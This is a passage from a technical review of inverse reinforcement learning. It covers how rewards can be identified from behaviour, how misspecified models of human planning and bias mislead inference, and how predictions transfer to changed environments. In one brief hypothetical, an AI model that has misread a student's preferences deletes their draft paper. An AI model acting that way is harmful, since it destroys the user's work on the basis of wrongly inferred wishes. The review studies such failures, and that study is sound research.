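If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is much larger, because every state has a free number at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) prefer rewards that change as rarely as possible. In the two-decision example, the log-policy reward for moving from A would have to change from −0.45 to −0.69, while the true reward explains both decisions without changing.

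The algorithm by Shehab and colleagues starts at the deadline and works backwards. It finds the longest final period that a single reward can explain, then repeats the search for the time before it. They proved that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in reasonable computing time. The reward for each period still may not be unique, because several rewards may explain the same period and the algorithm returns only one of them.

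They also consider rewards made from as few features as possible when the observer doesn't know the features in advance. This means finding a matrix of rewards with the lowest possible rank, which is hard, so they use approximations. Even unique rewards would not determine the features, because features x and y can produce exactly the same rewards as x + y and x − y with different weights.

Both approaches use a form of Occam's razor, but they fix the planner first, which rules out the negated pair. They can still lead to the wrong reward. A hiker who gradually gets tired has a reward that changes at every step, but an observer who looks for the fewest changes may infer a few sudden ones. Observing the behavior can't correct this mistake, because some reward with the fewest changes exists for every softmax policy.

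### Which assumptions can data contradict?

In the table below, "sometimes" means that some behavior would contradict the assumption, but behavior consistent with it would not confirm it. All rows except the second assume a softmax agent with a known temperature.

| Assumption | What the observer can determine | Can behavior contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents or environments with the same reward | The reward up to a constant, if the rank test succeeds | Sometimes |
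| An optimal agent with a state-only reward, in environments the observer chooses | The reward up to scale and a constant | Sometimes |
| A known reward for one action in each state | The exact reward | No |
| A known average reward in each state | The exact reward | No, but data on outcomes can |
| A state-only reward | The reward up to a constant, if the actions' effects vary enough | Sometimes |
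| A reward that stays the same until a deadline, with a known final reward | The reward up to a constant, if the agent can reach all states and no fixed cycle constrains it | Sometimes |
| A reward made from known features | The weights, if the extended rank test succeeds; in some cases only up to a constant | Sometimes |
| As few changes in the reward as possible | The smallest number of changes, but not always the reward | No |
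| As few unknown features as possible | An approximate solution, but not unique features | No |

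## Assumptions about how the agent plans

A softmax agent makes random mistakes, but people often make systematic ones. A smoker who keeps failing to quit makes the same mistake every day, and an observer who assumes random errors will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke. More data will make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. Researchers have tried to allow for such mistakes by writing specific biases into the planner or by learning the planner from data.

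### Naming the biases in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models an agent that may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) times as much as the same reward now. Such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to it. It also prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), but it changes its mind when day 30 arrives. An agent with a constant discount factor would never reverse its preference in this way.

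Such an agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees the reversal. In one example, Alice, who is "naive", doesn't expect to be tempted. She sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who is "sophisticated", takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer can infer from Alice's path that she values the café more than the donuts, since otherwise she would have gone to another branch of the donut shop closer to her starting point. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

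The model infers the agent's utilities together with its beliefs, its discounting, the noise in its choices, and whether it is consistent, naive or sophisticated. None of these candidate agents tries to minimize its own utility, so the model excludes the pair of negated planner and negated reward.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the agent was well informed and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people, who weren't told that the agent was well informed, saw only one of the routes and wrote their own explanations. This group mentioned false beliefs (perhaps Alice didn't know the closer branch was open) and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

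In a third experiment, the agent chose donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would draw the same conclusion as the model. These experiments also compare the model's inferences with human judgments rather than with preferences known to be correct.

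A bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one it is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

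### Learning the planner from data

Any list of biases is likely to be incomplete, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map of the world and a reward function and returns a policy. An observer who knows the rewards can adjust the network until it reproduces the agent's behavior. The observer can instead hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

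Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because an agent that always minimizes the negated reward also plans in the same way everywhere. Each of their two algorithms therefore adds another assumption:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
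- Algorithm 2 assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

They tested both algorithms on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. One agent was optimal, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. A myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

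Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by finding the best policy for it and calculating what share of the maximum true reward that policy earned. The table averages their results over the noiseless and noisy agents.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Noiseless agents | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
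| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning instead of a network, assuming near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. For the optimal agent, exact planning obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. The table supports their conclusion for noiseless agents, including the biased ones. For noisy agents, however, the wrong assumption about noise reduced the reward far more than the approximation did.

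Without the near-optimal start, Algorithm 2 found almost worthless rewards but predicted behavior better than the full algorithm did. When the walls in the optimal agent's grids moved, it predicted 72.4% of the agent's actions, compared with 63.6%. It had found a planner and a reward that fit together well, and the agent's behavior could not show that the reward was wrong.

Algorithm 1 avoids this by relying on known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did when they inferred what players believed about Lunar Lander. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a separate planner. It allows for arbitrarily poor behavior, but someone must supply correct rewards for the training examples. Both methods also need new tasks to resemble the training tasks, but Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different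 kinds of tasks.

### Planners with limited computation

People make many mistakes because they can't think everything through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. If such an agent walks into a dead end, it may not have looked far enough ahead. An observer can therefore infer the agent's goal even from a plan that fails.

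*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies this idea when there are too many possible goals to check them all, as when someone spells an unknown word by stacking lettered blocks. If the person puts "i" on "n", the method adds "pink" as a possible goal, then drops it if they put "t" on "p". *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) builds on it with an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their instructions. The assistant acts alongside the person, so it must not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants.

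Limited attention can also cause mistakes. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not care about the cyclist or may not have noticed them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from an agent's actions what it tends to overlook. They demonstrated the method in real driving scenarios from Waymo's data, but the drivers were trained AI agents.

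All these methods fix the general form of the planner in advance and estimate the rest. They can correct for shallow planning or poor attention, but they may misread other mistakes as preferences.

### A mistake that looks like a preference

*Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The effort of writing it has a reward of −1, and the paper later earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. An optimal agent would write the paper on the first day or never. If Alice waits, an observer who assumes she is optimal will conclude that R is less than 1, so the paper isn't worth the effort to her.

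Hyperbolic discounting explains the same delay differently. Suppose Alice is naive, discounts by 1/(1 + d), and receives R = 2.5 the day after she writes the paper. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Writing tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she plans to wait. She makes the same calculation every day until the last, when she has to choose between 0.25 and nothing, and writes the paper.

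Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice, both allowing for noise. After she had waited six days, the model that assumed optimality gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she wrote it on the last day, this model treated all her behavior as noise, and its estimate of R returned to about where it had started. The model that allowed hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

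Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

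Checking predictions may not reveal such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person loves boring tasks predicts 99% of this behavior. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of it, but a few small errors about how the person plans would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

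### Which wrong models are harmless

An observer can be wrong about the planner and still infer a useful reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard models of the planner still allow this when the observer has complete data. They require the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same way.

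A Boltzmann-rational model meets the first standard if the agent takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. Suppose an agent in the two-state world takes the best action 60% of the time, however much better it is than the alternative. With λ = 1, the observer infers that the best action is better by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in both states, although the true differences are 0.9 at A and 1.9 at B. The inferred reward still makes it optimal to move at A and stay at B, but it gets other comparisons wrong. Starting from A, moving back and forth forever appears about 2.1 better than staying put, when in fact both are worth 0.

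Both the Boltzmann-rational model and the softmax model must be right about everything except the temperature to rank all policies correctly. The softmax model is less robust than the Boltzmann-rational model by the first standard, because the best action is not always the one a softmax agent chooses most often.

Skalse and Abate proved that the optimality model tolerates no errors. An observer who assumed that the 60% agent was optimal would see it take both actions in both states and have to conclude that the actions were always equally good. That is true only under a zero reward or one of its shaped versions.

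Under any of these models, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward with the wrong best policy if the agent's actions have any effect on the next state. This is because potential shaping that preserves the best policy with one discount factor can change it with another. Suppose an agent in the two-state world has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.89. The observer could infer a reward of 890 for moving from A to B, −109 for staying at B, −1,000 for moving from B to A and 0 for staying at A. With γ = 0.89, this is the original reward plus potential shaping, so it fits the agent's behavior perfectly. But a helper that used this reward with γ = 0.9 would stay at A forever, because going to B and staying there would be worth 890 − 0.9 × 109 / (1 − 0.9) = −91.

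Wrong dynamics have a similar effect when the reward depends on the next state. A reward of 1 if a move succeeds and −999 if it fails averages 0 when the chance of failure is 0.1%. If the true chance is 0.2%, the average is −1.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured these errors with the 0-to-1 distance that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed. Skalse and Abate could not guarantee any error bound below 0.5, however small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics. At a distance of 0.5, the inferred reward gives almost no information about the true one.

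They also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to rewards that are almost exactly opposite. In the two-state world, a softmax agent with λ = 1 stays at B 50.4% of the time when the reward for staying there is 0.01, and 49.6% of the time when it is −0.01. Excluding small rewards does not prevent this, because shaping can make a reward as large as required without affecting behavior.

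These are worst cases, and some involve implausible rewards, such as a gain of 890 for arriving somewhere and a loss of 109 for each step the agent stays there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the worst errors, but this works only if the true reward is among those that remain.

### How much small errors matter in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they also start with a negative result. If actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of observed actions, the agent's true planner could be almost identical to the assumed one and the inferred reward would still be badly wrong.

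Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. For certain rewards, the person is far more likely than the observer thinks to choose a number in one extremely narrow interval. The person's planner is otherwise the same as the one the observer assumes, but an observer who sees a number from that interval will misjudge the reward. They consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to be in exactly the places where the observer has data.

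They then prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence measures how much the action probabilities differ. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this assumption means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

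They also show that the divergence is at most proportional to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. This limit can be very loose. In the two-state world, the limit is 3.6 for an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, but the true divergence for a softmax agent is below 0.00001.

Hong and colleagues found no sudden failures of reward inference in their experiments. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent could go to a distant goal or stop at a closer square with a smaller reward. The agent either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually as this bias increased. The error also changed gradually in Lunar Lander, both for simulated players and for a policy trained to imitate 10 real people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed planner became more like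 this policy, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measure errors with the Euclidean distance, which can be small even between opposite rewards. Hong and colleagues' experiments avoid both problems because only one number in the reward was unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the reward couldn't include the arbitrary shaping used in Skalse and Abate's examples. The experiments are good evidence that approximate models of people work when the observer already knows the general form of the reward, but they don't show that such models would work when the observer knows almost nothing about what a person wants.

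### Why the model of mistakes is the hard part

Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that unlimited data would not solve the problem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version because it removes all limits on data and computing power, and he considers it wide open.

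A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI system do what the person would do. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes. The model of mistakes therefore determines what the system tries to achieve, and predictive accuracy cannot show whether that model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a similar result. The problem also appeared in practice in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where the planner that predicted best found a worthless reward.

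Christiano also doubts that anyone can write the model of mistakes by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He expects a model of human mistakes to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behavior. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

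He accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. Designing a city or running a company is different, because the consequences are much broader and people are further from rational. The experiments above fit this view, since they succeeded in small worlds with few possible goals.

### How people infer each other's goals

People infer what others want all the time, usually from far less data than Christiano's observer has. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied these inferences using short animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student walks past a Korean food truck to check a parking spot hidden behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to conclude that the student was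 hoping for a third truck, which serves Mexican food.

A model that assumed the student planned efficiently, given what he believed and could see, made judgments similar to people's. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same approach. Its model assigns a weight to each combination of a goal and a possible starting situation. After every action, it multiplies each weight by the probability that an agent with that goal would take that action in that situation.

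These inferences depend on assuming that the agent plans efficiently, since the negated pair fits the same walk. The experiments are evidence that people assume others are roughly rational, but they cannot show that this assumption is true, because they compare the model's output with people's judgments.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar assumption, the principle of charity. Donald Davidson (1973), in *Radical Interpretation*, considers how someone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out either one without the other. Davidson's solution is to prefer interpretations on which the speaker is mostly consistent and right by the interpreter's own standards.

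David Lewis (1974), in a paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a person could determine their beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his principles is that the beliefs and desires should give the person good reasons for what they do. This excludes the negated pair, whose agent always acts against its own desires, but not the greedy pair, whose agent has a good reason for each action because it wants to take that action. Another principle, which he calls charity, is that the beliefs and desires should be reasonable for someone with that person's history. Charity excludes the greedy pair, because it would be strange for a person to want every one of their actions for its own sake.

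### Are these assumptions empirical or normative?

Planning takes place in the brain, which suggests that claims about it are empirical. Psychologists can measure how far ahead people look, what they overlook and how they discount the future, and can test these measurements in new situations. Shah and colleagues add that we have strong prior knowledge of what people want in some tasks, so we can find out what mistakes they make.

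Armstrong and Mindermann treat beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational as normative assumptions. Even the choice between $100 and $110 shows a bias only if a dollar is worth the same to the person every day. Someone who needed money urgently on day 30 could make the same choices without being inconsistent.

One attempt to avoid judgments about rationality treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing power. A habit that looks foolish may save effort and work well in the environment where it developed. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could in theory redefine many biases as optimal and provide evidence about human planners. But they consider it extremely difficult in practice, and it still assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

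A third possibility, from Davidson and Lewis, is that some degree of rationality is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires at all. Someone who described a person with the negated pair would then be misusing the word "want", not giving a possible description that we lack the evidence to reject. Lewis thought that if someone proved that two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that fitting the behavior is not the only constraint, and they would accept that.

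This is a good answer to the most absurd pairs, but it leaves many ordinary disagreements open. When Alice eats donuts on her way to the café, her plan and her change of mind are both easy to understand, and neither is so irrational that we would say she has no desires. Evans and colleagues count her undiscounted utility as her real preference, so eating the donuts was a mistake. Someone else could say that she really wanted the donuts and was too strict with herself when she planned lunch. Better measurements of her discounting would let us predict more accurately when she gives in, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept them. Asking Alice would help only if we had already decided whether to trust the answer she gives at home or the one she gives outside the donut shop.

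## Predicting behavior in a changed environment

Two people can disagree about whether Alice really wanted the donuts and still agree about what she will do on her next walk to the café. Their disagreement starts to matter when her surroundings change or when someone tries to help her. Knowing the planner doesn't remove this problem. All rewards that fit a softmax agent's policy predict the same behavior in an unchanged environment, but they can predict different behavior under new dynamics.

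### Swapping the effects of two actions

The observer who wrongly assumed that "stay" has a reward of 0 everywhere inferred a reward of 9 for moving at A and −10 for moving at B. These rewards fit the softmax agent's policy perfectly. Now suppose the agent knows that the two actions at A have swapped effects, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves it at A.

| Plan, starting at A | Value under the true reward | Value under the inferred reward |
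|---|---|---|
| Choose "stay" to reach B, then stay there | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Choose "move" at A forever | 0 | 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 |

An optimal agent with the true reward goes to B and stays there. One with the inferred reward repeats "move" at A forever. If it started at B, it would accept a reward of −10 to leave, because −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71. A helper that used the inferred reward would therefore get none of the 9 in true reward that the real agent could have had.

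The observer's predictions fail just as badly. With λ = 1, the real agent at A still heads for B 67% of the time, since both actions there have a reward of 0 and only their names have changed. Using the inferred reward, the observer predicts that the agent will do so less than once in 100 billion visits.

The inferred reward fails because it pays the agent for choosing "move", when the agent only valued "move" for leading to B. It is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, but the shaping term was calculated from the old dynamics. After a change, the remaining error for each action is

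γ × (expected Φ of the next state under the old dynamics − expected Φ under the new dynamics)

The error is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 for "move" at A, −9 for "stay" at A, and zero at B, where the actions have the same effects as before.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

Letting the reward depend on the next state solves this particular problem. The shaping term then depends on where the agent actually ends up, so going from A to B adds 9 whichever action takes it there, and the shaping theorem guarantees the same optimal policies under any dynamics. But such rewards also allow redistribution, which keeps an action's average reward the same only under the old dynamics.

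Skalse and colleagues proved (Theorem 4.2) that any true reward can be redistributed so that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, its expected value for each state and action under the new dynamics equals any number we choose. Redistribution doesn't change Q-values or policies under the old dynamics, so a reward learned from either can be arbitrarily wrong for every action whose effects change.

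The proof needs only two equations for each state and action. The new reward's average must stay the same under the old probabilities and equal the target under the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

Suppose moving from A succeeds 80% of the time and has an average reward of 0, and the success rate then rises to 90%. A reward of 200 for success and −800 for failure fits the old data, since 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 800 = 0. Its new average is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 800 = 100. Rewards of −200 and 800 also fit the old data, but their new average is −100. If the success rate rose only to 80.1%, an average of 100 would require rewards of 20,000 and −80,000. A small change in the dynamics therefore does great harm only if the observer considers enormous rewards possible. The theorem allows such rewards, but many applications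 could rule them out.

The theorem also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, and an observer who knows the Q-function and the agent's beliefs can predict the agent's behavior under any new dynamics. An observer who knows only the policy still can't determine the shaping, so the swapped-action failure remains, but the errors are no longer arbitrary. In the two-state world, a single unknown number, Φ(B) − Φ(A), determines all of them.

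Neither form of reward helps if the new environment lets the agent reach states it could never reach before. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward for those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

According to Rawat and Rust, the Danish car study found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher gasoline tax could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Such a prediction doesn't require a unique reward if all the rewards that fit the data lead to it. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when this happens for softmax agents and a broader class of similar models.

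Potential shaping explains the positive results. Suppose two rewards differ only by potential shaping and the dynamics stay the same. Adding the same known amounts to both rewards preserves this difference, so they predict the same new behavior. Multiplying both rewards by 2 doubles the potential, but the predictions still match. They also match after an action is removed, if the remaining actions have the same effects as before.

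However, the observer can mispredict the effect of changing only some rewards by a percentage. Doubling the reward for staying at B raises it from 1 to 2, and the real softmax agent would then stay there 98% of the time instead of 84%. But the reward from the false anchor is 0 for staying at B, so the observer predicts that doubling it will have no effect.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving earns a scrap value of 10. The observer knows the firm's operating profits and behavior, but has to assume one of these amounts to infer the other two. Assuming a scrap value of 0 makes entry appear to earn 0.5. Assuming a fixed cost of 0 gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behavior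 perfectly.

The table shows the predicted probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is low. Before any change, it is 73.0%.

| Change | True costs | Scrap value assumed to be 0 | Fixed cost assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry cost replaced by that of a more profitable market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
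| High, medium and low demand become equally likely | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The two subsidies are really the same, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. But an observer who assumes a scrap value of 0 predicts that the percentage subsidy will slightly discourage entry, because it reduces an apparent gain. The welfare estimates are also wrong. The percentage subsidy raises this firm's value by 5.5, but the two wrong models predict a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 89.8.

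An observer who can predict an agent's behavior may still be unable to predict its welfare. If all of the agent's rewards doubled, the observer would know how it would act but not how much better off it would be, because the unknown potential would shift its value by different amounts before and after the doubling.

Changes in the dynamics are the hardest case. If T_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and b is any fixed reference action, the data identify the new behavior only if

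(I − γT_a)(I − γT_b)⁻¹

is the same before and after the change for every action a. This means that every change to the reward that counted as potential shaping under the old dynamics still counts as shaping under the new ones. Few changes satisfy this condition, and swapping the actions at A does not.

The observer can predict behavior after the change in demand in the last row because they know more about the reward. The firm cannot influence demand, and demand affects the firm's reward only through operating profits, which the observer has measured, not through the unknown costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that most published predictions of this kind are safe if the assumed form of the reward is right.

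Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had used an anchor, assuming that leaving land without crops has no cost or benefit of its own. They replaced this assumption with data on land prices, which they treated as a measure of the owner's value function. The prices supply the number for each state that behavior leaves undetermined. The new estimates contradicted the anchor. For example, taking land out of crops appeared to cost about $2,380 per acre on average in the first year, instead of nothing.

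Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a higher cost of replanting crops, such as a fertilizer tax might cause, and some differed even in direction. The old model had fitted the farmers' choices without any sign of this problem. The new model also has a weakness, because land prices measure an owner's value function only under further assumptions about the land market.

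When the rewards that fit an agent's behavior lead to different predictions, an observer can still report the range of those predictions. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds for quantities like average welfare and shows how mild assumptions about the reward can gradually narrow them.

### From two environments to a third

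An observer who has seen softmax agents with the same reward in two environments may be able to predict behavior in a third, even if the two policies don't determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that this is possible if and only if seeing an agent in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In that case, any reward that fits the first two policies gives the right policy in the third.

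The test extends the rank test for identifying the reward. Adding the third environment to the matrix of equations adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. The prediction is safe if the rank of the matrix rises by exactly |S|, so that the new equations determine the new values and don't further restrict the old ones. Both tests use only the dynamics and the discount factors.

In the investing firm example, observing the firm's policies at two levels of randomness in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, did not determine its reward. But the test showed that these two policies were enough to predict the firm's behavior at a level of 0.6.

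The prediction works because the firm's choices don't affect its productivity in any of the three environments, so an unknown reward for high productivity never affects those choices. If a new environment let the firm raise its productivity by training workers, that reward would affect its choices, and we could not predict from the old data how much training it would choose.

Observing behavior under two discount factors in one environment can also be enough to predict behavior under any other discount factor. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an action that can be taken before or after any other action without changing where the agent is likely to end up. On an unlimited grid, for instance, going up and then right leads to the same square as going right and then up. This fails at the edge of a finite grid, but the predictions in their grid experiment still held. They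 also give an example where the order of two actions matters and the prediction fails.

### A simulated ant with disabled legs

Fu and colleagues looked for state-only rewards that carry over to new dynamics. They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward under every set of dynamics in a chosen collection. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this definition. The reward from the false anchor is not disentangled for any collection that includes the two-state world both before and after the swap.

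In their main test, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from the movements of an expert, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant that had learned to run. They then disabled and shortened its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the disabled ant needs a different gait because it cannot move sideways. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the true reward, while the benchmark site Wizwand lists 130.3 for Fu and colleagues' method.

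In a second test, the experimenters moved a wall in a maze after the method had learned the reward. Only the version whose reward depended on the state alone consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. The swapped-action example showed the same kind of failure.

Later results with the ant were mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the test with Fu and colleagues' code for the environment but could not match the performance they had reported for their method. *oIRL* (2020) tried the method on two other altered ants, and it scored 134.3 when one leg was shorter but −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long. A state-only reward is a natural assumption for running in a given direction, so these failures may be due more to the difficulty of training than to non-identifiability.

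### When other agents change their strategy

An agent's environment can also change because somebody else behaves differently. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's unknown reward to choose a good strategy.

Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park half the time and the south the other half, and a poacher has to choose an area without knowing where they are. One poacher values the north at 4 when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded. Another values it at 2 in both cases. Both value the south at 1 whether or not it is guarded. The north is worth 2 on average to either poacher, so they behave identically. If the rangers started to patrol the north every day, the first would mostly go south, while the second would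 mostly keep going north.

Bergerault and colleagues proved that observing responses to a single strategy cannot always resolve this kind of ambiguity. In some games, no method can guarantee with more than 50% probability that the leader's loss will be below a certain fixed amount, no matter how many responses it uses.

Their solution is to vary the leader's strategy deliberately. They accept an inferred reward, even an incorrect one, if the leader's best strategy against a follower with that reward is nearly the best against the real follower. Their algorithm chooses strategies to which the follower's responses will be informative. The upper bound on its loss after K interactions is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so 100 times as many interactions reduce the bound to about a tenth. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task,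 actively choosing strategies led to better estimates of the reward and better patrols.

The guarantee assumes a softmax follower whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the follower doesn't try to mislead the leader. A poacher who knew that the rangers were experimenting might avoid the north for a while to make them stop guarding it.

### Bounds on choices in new settings

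Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can make its behavior unpredictable even if an observer knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will be best. They assume the system is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. They then ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

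In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them high blood pressure.

The training data show how patients who already had high blood pressure responded. Those who recovered made up 40% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The data don't show how the 60% of patients without high blood pressure would respond if theirs were high, so the AI could believe that all or none of them would recover. It may therefore expect a recovery rate of 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and 20% to 80% for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

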